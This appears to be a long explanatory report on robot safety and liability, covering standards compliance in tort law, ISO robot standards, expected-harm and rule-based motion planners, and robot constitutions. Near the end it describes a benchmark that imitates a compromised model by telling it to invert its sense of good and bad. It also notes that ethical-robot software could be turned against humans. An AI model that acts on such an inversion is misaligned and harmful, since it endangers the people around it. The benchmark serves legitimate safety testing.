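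Some states are exceptions and give compliance more weight. A Utah statute presumes that a product is not defective if it complies with certain standards, unless the claimant rebuts the presumption. Claimants suing Toyota overcame a similar presumption in Texas. Michigan went further for some drugs and made compliance practically conclusive.

Federal law can also displace a state claim altogether. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had a driver's airbag, because the federal regulator had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of protection. This happens only where Congress or the regulator has been fairly clear, and detailed regulations alone are not enough.

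Some courts, including Pennsylvania's, exclude proof of compliance from strict product liability claims, reasoning that it shifts attention from the product to how careful the maker was. A company sued there for both negligence and defective design, as Starship has been in Arizona, might be able to show the jury its certificate on the negligence claim but not the design claim.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to officially recognised standards is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. That presumption doesn't decide whether a company must compensate a person injured by its system.

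### The main robot standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standards that robot makers cite most often. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

| Standard | Status | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-2 | Second edition, February 2025 | Industrial robot applications and cells |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition still current in June 2026, with a final draft of its replacement awaiting approval | Personal care robots; the replacement covers service robots more generally |
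| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Self-balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public |

ISO (2025) says ISO 10218-2 covers an industrial installation from integration to decommissioning. In *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*, the American robotics trade association presents the revision as protection for workers. The British standards body BSI notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving from place to place, which is most of what a delivery robot does.

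Of the technical standards, ISO 13482 comes closest to addressing bystanders. The current edition lists three kinds of robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people (ISO, 2014). The draft replacement drops the people carriers and adds commercial service robots (ISO, 2024). It excludes anything faster than 20 km/h, as well as autonomous cargo transporters that fall under a separate electrical standard, IEC 63281-2-2, and it has no requirements for robots in road traffic. A sidewalk delivery robot may well be one of these transporters, so a company that cites ISO 13482 for one should explain why the standard applies.

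ISO 25785-1 covers a particular danger with humanoids, that they can fall over when they lose power. But ISO limits the project to industrial workplaces. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, so the standard may not appear until 2028. The draft of the new ISO 13482 has requirements on stability, including after a collision. Those requirements would have to suffice for a humanoid greeting customers in a shop, because ISO 25785-1 will not cover it even when finished.

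### Limits on how hard a robot may touch someone

Industrial robots traditionally work behind fences. In a collaborative application, a person works beside the moving robot, so engineers may have to limit how hard it can hit or squeeze them. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set force and pressure limits for this purpose. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes a revision that added requirements for collaborative applications to ISO 10218. According to *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, a page on the anonymous website Humanoid Liability, ISO/TS 15066 is now part of ISO 10218-2.

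Engineers need to check both force and pressure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot arm pushes someone with a force of 60 newtons, roughly the weight of a six-kilogram bag. Through a padded surface of 12 square centimetres, the average pressure is

60 ÷ 12 = 5 newtons per square centimetre.

Through a hard corner of half a square centimetre, it is

60 ÷ 0.5 = 120 newtons per square centimetre.

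The corner applies the same force but produces 24 times the pressure and could break the skin. Limits have to vary by body region because a push that a thigh can take might badly injure an eye or throat. Engineers must also decide whether to prevent pain or only injury, since pain usually begins at a lower force.

Those thresholds have to be measured on people, and a limit based on healthy adults of working age could be too high for a child or a frail pedestrian. When the current ISO 13482 appeared in 2014, ISO acknowledged that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury from impacts. Under a footnote in the 2024 draft of its replacement, anyone using figures from two older standards, including one on how fast parts of the body approach a machine, must consider whether they suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children." That requirement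 does not cover a child walking past a delivery robot, who is not an intended user.

The draft defines "allowed contact" as contact that the manufacturer permits. On a sidewalk, the manufacturer would decide how much contact a stranger has to put up with, whereas a person touched in a home or factory may at least have agreed to be near the robot.

A limit on contact also doesn't cover injuries from falls. A push too gentle to bruise can still make an older person fall and injure herself on the pavement. A robot that moves among pedestrians needs limits that prevent falls as well as painful contact.

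### Homes and pavements

The people most exposed to a new robot are often the least protected by its standard. ISO's projects on industrial mobile robots cover workplaces where the public is excluded or restricted. In September 2026 the American trade association added a standard on the duties of companies that use such robots, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). An employer can train its staff, mark the floor and discipline someone who climbs over a barrier, but a city can do very little of that on a sidewalk. ISO recognises this difference in an early draft of common requirements, which notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots.

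Information for users, part of the usual method for reducing risk, also fails to protect strangers. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 repeatedly lists safe design, then protective devices, then information for the user. A warning in the manual may help a buyer but not her neighbour's child, so the maker has to do more through design and protective devices. The draft does include a section on making people aware of the robot, which could help pedestrians if the robot has a suitable sound or light.

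Standards for robots in homes are not much more developed. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) reports that Figure AI was testing a humanoid in real homes in late 2025 and that Unitree was selling one for $4,900. It also reports that the American consumer safety regulator had not finalised any mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots. Visitors and children in those homes are bystanders too. In Britain, a report publicised in Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* asked the government for rules designed for home care robots.

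Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, thinks the new ISO 13482 won't fill the gap because it sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). But the 2024 draft requires verification for nearly every hazard and includes an example test for braking distance, so his criticism seems strongest for close physical contact.

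Other reviews find gaps. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue that current regulations suit neither highly autonomous robots nor ones that keep learning, and they recommend mandatory testing and certification. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most dealt with physical safety, while standards received less attention. China has moved faster than ISO on humanoids. It approved its first six national standards for them in October 2026, according to 家电网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026).

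### Whether compliance should protect the maker

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has met certain requirements. Hurwitz and Lu suspect that many AI firms want standards partly to get this protection, and the firms have a reasonable case. They must choose a design long before any jury sees it, and juries in two states may disagree about the same sensor. A committee of engineers can consider many hazards together, including new ones that a precaution might create, while a jury focuses on the hazard that injured the claimant. If courts give a company no credit for complying with a standard, it may also be tempted to skip the expensive parts.

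Ingold proposes a compromise in which makers that comply with an established safety framework would be liable only for negligence, while other makers would face strict liability. He accepts that this works only once somebody has defined compliance for each class of robot. He places delivery robots in a lower risk class than humanoids that care for people.

Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use early AI standards as evidence rather than as the legal standard of care. Car safety standards followed decades of crashes and lawsuits, but committees are writing AI standards before much of that experience exists. Some of the best-known AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, also focus on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including their risks. A company could follow ISO/IEC 42001 and still deploy a robot that reverses into people. Expert witnesses can still use such a standard to explain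 what competent development looks like or to show that a precaution was feasible.

For bystanders, the makeup of the committees is another reason for caution. Novanta, which takes part in the work on self-balancing robots, describes meetings of manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts, but does not mention pedestrians. Under a full safe harbour, pedestrians would bear the losses from any hazard the committee overlooked.

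A narrow presumption would be easier to defend. If a robot passes a demanding test for battery fires, a court might reasonably presume that its maker took enough care over that risk, unless the claimant shows otherwise. The presumption would not cover other risks, such as the robot reversing into someone. It should also apply only to the version tested, because a software update can change how a robot behaves without changing anything a passer-by could see.

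A claimant may also offer a patch released after her accident as proof that the company could have made the robot safer beforehand. The company will reply that this punishes it for improving the robot. American courts already restrict the use of later repairs as evidence of fault, and Hurwitz and Lu expect arguments about timing to become routine.

### Checking a claim that a robot "meets the standard"

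These questions are useful to a city official deciding on a permit as well as to a lawyer after an injury.

1. **Which edition?** Ask for the number, part and year, and whether the document is final. Even specialists slip here. Ingold wrote in March 2026 that ISO 13482 had been updated in 2025, but ISO still listed the 2014 edition as current that June.
2. **Which setting?** Compare the standard's scope and exclusions with the robot's actual route. A certificate for a warehouse is poor evidence about a school crossing.
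3. **Which people?** Find out whose bodies supplied the limits on force, and whether anyone tested the robot around children, blind pedestrians, wheelchair users and people who fall easily.
4. **Who tested it?** The maker may have tested its own robot, or an outside laboratory may have checked only a few clauses. Ask for the full report, including failed tests and the conditions in which the robot passed.
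5. **What changed after a software update?** Match the version in the report to the version running on the street or at the time of the accident. If they differ, ask which tests the company repeated and why it thought the others were still valid.

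## Programming a robot to minimise expected harm

A safety standard may limit how fast a robot moves or how hard it presses against someone, but the robot can still move in thousands of ways within those limits. The planner, the software that picks the next movement, requires some way to rank the possible movements. One approach from machine ethics ranks them by expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity.

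### How the planner picks a movement

1. Predict where each nearby person may go in the next few seconds, and how likely each path is.
2. List the movements the robot could make, such as braking, swerving or carrying on.
3. For each movement, estimate the probability and the severity of an injury to each person.
4. Multiply the two, apply any extra weight the designers have given that person, and add up the results.
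5. Add the cost of any delay.
6. Start the movement with the lowest total, then repeat the whole calculation a fraction of a second later.

As a formula, the total cost *J* of a possible movement *u* is

*J*(*u*) = Σ [*wᵢ* × *pᵢ*(*u*) × *hᵢ*(*u*)] + *c* × *t*(*u*)

Here *i* stands for each person nearby, and Σ means the sum over all of them. For each person, *p* is the probability of injury, *h* is its severity and *w* is the weight. *t* is the delay in seconds, and *c* is the penalty for each second.

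Suppose a delivery robot comes up behind a woman with a cane on a narrow sidewalk while a man walks toward the robot. In this invented example, the company prices delay at two cents a second and gives each person a weight of one.

| Movement | Expected harm to the woman | Expected harm to the man | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at full speed | 1 in 100,000 × $100,000 = $1.00 | 1 in 1 million × $50,000 = $0.05 | None | $1.05 |
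| Pass slowly | 1 in 500,000 × $50,000 = $0.10 | 1 in 1 million × $20,000 = $0.02 | 5 seconds = $0.10 | $0.22 |
| Wait until the sidewalk widens | 1 in 5 million × $50,000 = $0.01 | None | 30 seconds = $0.60 | $0.61 |

With delay priced at two cents a second, the planner passes slowly. That rate is $72 an hour, which is high for a late dinner. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) cites a US Department of Transportation value of $13.30 for an hour of a person's travel time. At that rate, waiting costs about 12 cents in total and passing slowly costs about 14, so the robot would wait.

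### A robot that tried to save two others

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, tested a simpler version on real robots. A small wheeled robot had to cross an arena without entering a "hole" that existed only in software. Another robot, standing in for a human, could not detect the hole and drove towards it. Twice a second, a simulator called the consequence engine projected about 30 possible movements ten seconds ahead and scored the danger to each robot. In the paper's illustration, a safe outcome scores 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. If the stand-in was equally safe whatever the first robot did, the first robot chose its movement based only on its own safety. Otherwise it made the movement that was least dangerous for the stand-in, even at some risk to itself.

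When there was one stand-in, the robot rescued it every time. The researchers then added a second, heading for the hole at the same moment. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to Winfield's (2014) blog post about the experiment. These counts match the paper's figures of at least one rescue in about 58% of runs and two in 9%. In the videos of the failures, the robot started toward one stand-in, turned toward the other and reached neither, although it had time to save one.

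Any planner that keeps recalculating expected harm can switch back and forth between two options with nearly equal totals if nothing commits it to its previous choice. A delivery robot that hesitates like this in front of a pedestrian may be harder to avoid than one that does something slightly worse but predictable. Engineers can reduce the problem by adding a small penalty for changing plans.

Later work checked and extended the design. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied formal verification to it, using logic to prove properties of the program. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) adapted the idea for a humanoid robot. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), this version's engine specified what the robot should not do, rather than what it should do. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), a robot predicted which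 button a stand-in for a human was approaching and waved its arms if the button was the wrong one. The software predicted rewards for both the robot and the human, so a designer could use it against the human by scoring only the robot's reward.

### Spreading the risk among road users

Minimising total expected harm can be unfair to some people. Goodall describes a Google patent in which a car between a truck and a small car moves away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes, without having agreed to the added risk.

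Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to build fairness into the calculation. Their planner scores harm from 0 to 1, using a model fitted to American crash records. The model considers speed, mass, angle and point of impact, but not age or sex, and treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people in vehicles. Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more in a collision. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian undergoes about 95% of the total change in speed.

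The planner first sets aside any movement above a maximum acceptable risk, unless nothing better is available. It then compares the rest by comfort, progress and a risk cost:

*J*(risk) = *w*(B) × *J*(B) + *w*(E) × *J*(E) + *w*(M) × *J*(M) − *w*(B) × *J*(R)

- ***J*(B)** is the average risk to everyone involved, so it measures total risk.
- ***J*(E)** is the average difference in risk between any two people, so it favours equality.
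- ***J*(M)** is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, scaled down because such harms are rare. It represents concern for the worst-off.
- ***J*(R)** is a discount on risks to people who are responsible for creating them, for example by breaking traffic rules.

Each *w* is the weight given to that principle.

The researchers compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights for the principles. In the 100 highest risks recorded for each group, the ethical planner put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much less risk than the selfish one did, while the risk to its own car was similar. In the collisions that occurred in the simulations, the ethical and selfish planners did about the same total harm to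 people outside the car, though there were few collisions to compare.

The simulated road users never reacted to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility discount out of the test.

The discount could make the planner give less weight to a child's risk because she ran into the road. A court might reduce her damages for that, but it would still expect a driver to try just as hard not to hit her. Geisslinger and colleagues keep the discount below 100%, and they accept that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

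The equality term can also make the planner prefer a movement that raises one person's risk and lowers nobody's. Suppose the terms have equal weights, a pedestrian's risk is 0.02 and the passenger's is zero. The average risk is 0.01 and the difference is 0.02, which add up to 0.03. If another movement raises the passenger's risk to 0.01 and leaves the pedestrian's unchanged, the average is 0.015 and the difference is 0.01, which add up to 0.025. With everything else unchanged, the planner would prefer the second movement because its total is lower.

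*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) reused most of this cost function in a system that learns by trial and error, and tested it on 75 unseen scenarios from real traffic. Under the strictest risk limit, the ethical version's average risk to others was 0.071, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for a baseline with no risk term. The ethical version was also safer for its own car than the selfish one, though not under the loosest limit. The tests assumed perfect perception.

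In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) designed a planner that also accounts for risk as other road users would see it, since a driver may not know that a car is in her blind spot. In 683 simulated scenarios, the risk to the planner's own car was 7.5% to 8.7% higher than with a selfish planner, while the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. A planner that ignored the risk to its own car did worst overall. The scenarios covered merging, a highway and a T-junction, so they are weak evidence about robots on sidewalks.

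### Who sets the weights

The maker usually chooses the numbers that go into the formula. Goodall reproduces a table from another Google patent, about a car deciding whether to change lanes for a better view of a traffic light. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing a camera's view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, so its penalty is also 1. Interfering with a planned right turn has a magnitude of 50. These numbers are only examples, and Google may never have used them, but they treat hitting a pedestrian as 2,000 times as bad as interfering with a turn. Li and Okhrin's system gets 25 points for arriving and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road, although a separate limit on risk also restrains it.

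Makers also have a commercial reason to favour passengers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed Americans online in six studies. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% approved, on average, when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian. In another study, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they would be to buy a car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. Regulation also made people less willing to buy, with the median likelihood falling from 59 without a rule requiring such sacrifices to 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a rule could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

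Those surveys described deaths that were certain, while a planner mostly distributes small risks. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a driverless car between two other road users. On average, participants moved it away from the vehicle with more people in it, even when they imagined riding in the driverless car and the move increased their own risk. They gave a cyclist only slightly more room than a car with one occupant. Their answers had no consequences for them, so this doesn't prove that people would buy a car that drives this way. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants were also more likely to favour saving pedestrians as the risk to them rose.

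The dilemma is milder for a delivery robot because it carries no passengers. Its maker has to weigh a bystander's safety against a customer's wait, and few customers would openly demand that faster delivery take priority.

### The Hand formula in software

The planner does the same arithmetic as the Hand formula. In the sidewalk example, passing slowly costs 10 cents in delay and prevents 93 cents of expected harm, so the formula requires it. Waiting costs another 50 cents and prevents only 11 cents of expected harm, so the formula doesn't require waiting.

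A jury makes this comparison after one injury and need not name any figures, but a planner's designers have to set the figures in advance for every robot in the fleet. If the fleet makes three million such passes a year, passing slowly injures about six people in the woman's position, while waiting would injure fewer than one. By having its robots pass slowly, the company chooses to save time worth $1.5 million rather than prevent injuries valued at $330,000.

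The software can also record the choice. Goodall considers this an advantage because investigators can trace why a vehicle acted as it did and adjust the settings. The woman's lawyer could use the same record to show a jury that the company priced delay at $72 an hour. The jury could also consider precautions that the planner could never choose, such as a better sensor or a wider route.

Adding up small benefits can also make a robot less careful when more people are in a hurry. Goodall gives a federal value of $9.4 million for preventing a death. If a passenger's time is valued at $13.30 an hour, a ten-second wait for one passenger costs as much as a 1 in 254 million chance of killing a pedestrian. For a driverless bus with 50 passengers, the equivalent chance is about 1 in 5 million, so the planner will accept fifty times the risk to the same pedestrian to avoid the same wait.

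### Tiny probabilities and hidden people

The totals depend on probabilities that nobody can measure precisely. If the woman's real chance of injury during a slow pass is 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 500,000, the movement costs $1.12 and the robot should have waited. A few thousand safe passes would not reveal the error. A planner that compares many movements also tends to choose ones whose danger it has underestimated, because the mistake lowers their calculated cost.

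Tolksdorf and colleagues found that their prediction network often produced physically impossible forecasts and was too confident about the first moments. They switched to a simpler method when a forecast exceeded an acceleration limit. Geisslinger and colleagues apparently used the same network.

A robot's estimate of expected harm may leave out people it hasn't detected. This matters for cases like the Santa Monica collision, where the girl came out from a line of cars. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) tested a planner that allows for people it cannot see. When a simulated pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, the planner stopped and let the pedestrian cross, while a version without this feature swerved past with 0.3 metres to spare. But the researchers assumed that a hidden pedestrian moves at no more than 0.84 metres per second, which is a slow walk, and a running child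 would move faster.

In *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a planner that allowed for hidden road users took 1.48 times as long to cross an intersection, but its collision rate was up to 6.14 times lower. Whether that is worthwhile again depends on how much is lost through delay.

### Whose attitude to risk

Suppose one movement carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1,000 bruise and another a 1 in 1 million chance of a $1 million permanent injury. Both have an expected cost of $1, so the basic formula ranks them equally. Someone who worries most about the worst outcome would prefer the first, while someone who ignores tiny probabilities would prefer the second. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that a car's preferred path also depends on how its designers measure risk and how much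 they accept.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to choose an AI agent's attitude to risk. The agent can be a proxy that copies its user's attitude, or a tool whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. Copying the user makes sense when she alone bears the loss, as in the paper's example of taking a chance on getting a table at a popular restaurant, but it makes little sense when a stranger could break a hip. Negligence law doesn't let a bold driver take more risks with pedestrians than a timid one, and a bold owner shouldn't be able to take more risks with bystanders by changing a robot's settings.

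The robot can't ask each bystander about her attitude to risk either. It seems best to fix a cautious setting for injuries to bystanders and let the user choose only how much delay or cost she will accept for herself. Geisslinger and colleagues are more open to individual choice, though they also want all road users to agree on the settings.

### Caps and priority weights

Defenders of expected-harm planning can answer many of these objections by changing the formula. If the company in the sidewalk example multiplies harm to bystanders by five, passing slowly costs 70 cents and waiting costs 65, so the robot waits. Goodall suggests making the value of a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely, so that a planner cannot treat a nearly certain death as an ordinary expense.

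If the weights on harm are set very high, the robot may never move, so the planner also has to count the harm that stopping can cause, for example on a kerb ramp.

A cap on the risk of each movement prevents many small conveniences from justifying a serious risk to one person, but it is not enough because small risks add up. Suppose robots pass a garage attendant 50 times a day, 250 days a year. If every pass carried a 1 in 1 million chance of killing her, her yearly risk would be about 1 in 80. Keeping it below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public would require an average risk per pass below 1 in 125 million. The operator would need to track risk by place over a whole year, which a planner that covers only the next few seconds can't do.

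## Programming a robot to follow fixed rules

Engineers who want a usable fixed rule have to decide how much risk it permits and what the robot may assume about other people, even though such a rule seems not to need the weight for delay and the probability for every injury that an expected-harm planner does. The most famous fixed rule, the First Law of Robotics from a 1942 short story by Isaac Asimov, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. A delivery robot could not act on this law, because everything it can do carries some risk. It may hit a pedestrian if it passes her, or trap a wheelchair user in the road if it stops. If the law forbids any chance of injury, the robot can't even stand still, but if it forbids only injury that is certain, it rules out almost nothing.

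### A formula for following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes automated driving technology, tried to write fixed rules for driving. They presented their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as a mathematical interpretation of a driver's duty of care. It starts from five common-sense rules. Drivers shouldn't run into the car ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way. They should take care where their view is blocked, and they must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

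The first of these becomes a minimum distance, *d*, between a car and the one in front:

*d* = *v*(r) × *ρ* + ½ × *a* × *ρ*² + (*v*(r) + *a* × *ρ*)² ÷ (2 × *b*) − *v*(f)² ÷ (2 × *B*)

Here *v*(r) and *v*(f) are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within set limits, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes at *B*.

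Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 mph. The response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 3 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s².

- **Rear car before it responds:** 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 m
- **Rear car while braking from 21.5 m/s:** 21.5² ÷ 8 = 57.8 m
- **Front car while braking:** 20² ÷ 16 = 25 m

The minimum distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

The proof that this works is fairly simple. Before the cars can collide, the gap has to shrink below the minimum, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to respond and stop. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues extended the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and concluded that nobody would ever collide if all road users followed the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program for checking proofs, to confirm the result for cars following one another, and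 extended the proof to runnable code.

A proof of safety is attractive when the alternative is counting deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a company would have to drive 30 billion miles to show that its cars were a thousand times safer than human drivers, and might have to start again after changing one line of code.

But the proof holds only while other people stay within the assumed limits. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 48 metres. With only 43, it could hit the front car at about 14 mph. Read literally, the definitions would make the front car responsible because it braked too hard, even if a child had run in front of it, but I doubt many courts would agree.

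Assuming that the car ahead can brake harder makes the rule safer but increases the distance between cars. If the car ahead could stop instantly, the minimum following distance would be 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues want regulators to choose the figures. Regulators would therefore still have to decide what is reasonable, but they would express that decision in a few numbers that anyone can inspect.

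### Pedestrians and blocked views

RSS applies the same method to pedestrians, with different numbers and rules of priority. On a typical residential street the pedestrian has priority, so a car must be able to stay out of any space she could reach before she stops. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate a radius of 50 centimetres for someone standing still and about 15 metres for someone running at 10 km/h, although their formula seems to give only about 5 metres for the runner with the same inputs. If a car enters her path from further away than that and she runs into it, she is responsible under RSS.

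On some roads with a sidewalk, cars have priority, and the software may assume that nobody will suddenly run into the road. If someone does step out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If it doesn't have room, the car is not responsible for hitting them.

That is roughly how people drive past an adult waiting at a crossing. It is too lenient for a seven-year-old chasing a ball toward the kerb. A careful driver would slow down before the child reached the road, and a court could find a driver negligent for waiting until the child got there. Engineers could use more cautious assumptions for children, but the car would have to recognise a child and somebody would have to choose the values for those assumptions.

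Rules for hidden people are harder still to write, because a car that allowed for the fastest possible vehicle behind every building could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore lets the software assume that hidden road users keep within certain speeds, which can vary with the place and with who has priority. For a child behind a parked car, Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues let the software assume that she will not dash out.

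The outcome of a case like the Santa Monica collision would probably depend on this assumption. A regulator could require cars to allow for running children beside a school at drop-off time, which would make them slow down. Without such a requirement, a car could follow RSS perfectly and still hit a child whose behaviour any parent would have predicted. Negligence law treats children running into the road as foreseeable, so a maker could not defend the assumption merely by citing the proof that relies on it.

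### Ranking rules that conflict

RSS mostly avoids conflicts between its rules. It sets a limit on how the robot car may accelerate for each nearby car, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies all of them. To keep this property, its designers had to leave out some duties. Their example is a duty to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind, which could contradict the duty to brake for the car in front.

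In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the driverless car company nuTonomy accept that rules will conflict, so they rank them by priority. Each rule in a rulebook gives a movement a score for how badly it breaks the rule. A speed limit might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against hitting people might measure the energy transferred to their bodies. Under such a rule, a car that cannot avoid a collision will still brake as hard as it can to reduce that energy.

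When every rule is ranked, the planner compares movements by the top rule and uses the next one only to break ties. For example, a car that can't stop in time for an obstacle in its lane crosses the double line if the other lane is empty, because avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind the line. Designers can leave two rules unranked or add local rules at the bottom of the ranking. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that rules can come from local culture and consumers' expectations as well as traffic law.

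A strict ranking of rules prevents small conveniences from adding up to outweigh a serious danger. Fifty passengers in a hurry can't justify more risk to a pedestrian than one passenger can. But if the top rule counts even the tiniest risk to people, a delivery robot will nearly always have to wait rather than pass, and it may never get past anyone. Designers therefore need a threshold below which they treat a risk as zero. To choose it, they have to decide how much precaution is enough, even though the ranking seemed to make that decision unnecessary.

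The order of the rules also matters. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can either hit something in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by others, so the car stays in its lane and protects the oncoming driver, who has done nothing wrong. But applied literally, the same ranking would have a car hit a pedestrian who had stepped out carelessly rather than scrape a parked van, because only the scrape would be the car's fault. RSS has a similar gap, since it requires a car to avoid an accident only if it can do so without causing another. The examples in the rulebooks paper are illustrations, not nuTonomy's actual rules, and a higher-ranked rule against injuring people would solve the problem.

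### The German ethics rules

Germany's government commission on the ethics of automated driving adopted twenty rules in 2017. One requires cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. For unavoidable accidents, the rules prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, so a car may not deliberately kill one person to save three. People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who had no part in them.

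The last rule strongly protects bystanders. If a car carrying three passengers is about to hit a wall, the rule forbids saving them by swerving onto the sidewalk and killing someone there. A planner that only minimised expected harm might swerve.

It is less clear who counts as uninvolved. A woman standing on the sidewalk surely does, but a woman crossing the road is taking part in traffic, although she poses hardly any danger to others. "Sacrifice" also poorly describes most of what a planner does. For example, moving half a metre toward the sidewalk might cut a passenger's risk of death by 1 in 1,000 and raise a pedestrian's by 1 in a million (these figures are invented). The commission's rules set no threshold for deciding whether that is allowed.

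The commission also accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. This can be consistent with the ban on offsetting if the programming lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who the victims will be. The ban is harder to reconcile with programming that makes passengers safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk. The commission thought that a true choice between one life and another depends too much on the circumstances to be standardised.

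### Putting the law into code

Rules can also come from the law that already applies to human drivers. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) encoded rules on junctions from the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users. They wrote the rules in a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into logic. The program then checked whether simulated cars were allowed to enter a junction. Other software recorded possible violations, to be checked later for exceptions.

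The Highway Code uses "MUST" for legal requirements and words like "should" for most of its advice on good driving. A requirement to stop at a line is easy to encode, but the same rule also tells drivers to wait for a safe gap in the traffic, so somebody has to define "safe", perhaps with a formula like the one in RSS. Sartor and colleagues accept that advice such as taking extra care may need additional rules to represent common sense. Their simulation had three roads and two junctions, and they assumed that the cars' sensors were always right.

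Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model for automated driving, had precise equations, but according to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), nobody had expressed its rules in a logic that would let people derive their consequences. That paper restated the rules as obligations and permissions, including an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued more broadly that developers should design AI agents of all kinds to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They focused mainly on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and on agents that work on computers. A robot designed this way could refuse a customer's order to cross on red. Negligence law would give it much less guidance, because an instruction to obey that law is just an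 instruction to be reasonable.

### Written constitutions for robots

When asked about Asimov's laws in 2009, a roboticist objected that they are in English and that nobody knew how to program a robot to follow English rules. This is no longer much of an obstacle, because many new robots run on language models or on vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, and developers can give these models rules in ordinary English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of rules a constitution.

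Researchers at Google DeepMind also built a test called the ASIMOV benchmark. Some of its questions come from photographs of homes and offices that an image generator altered to add a danger, such as a small child next to the robot. Others come from American hospital records of injuries or from invented dilemmas. The model judges whether an instruction is undesirable or, if it has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The model's score is how often it agrees with people's answers. In a second version, the researchers imitated a compromised system by telling the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution.

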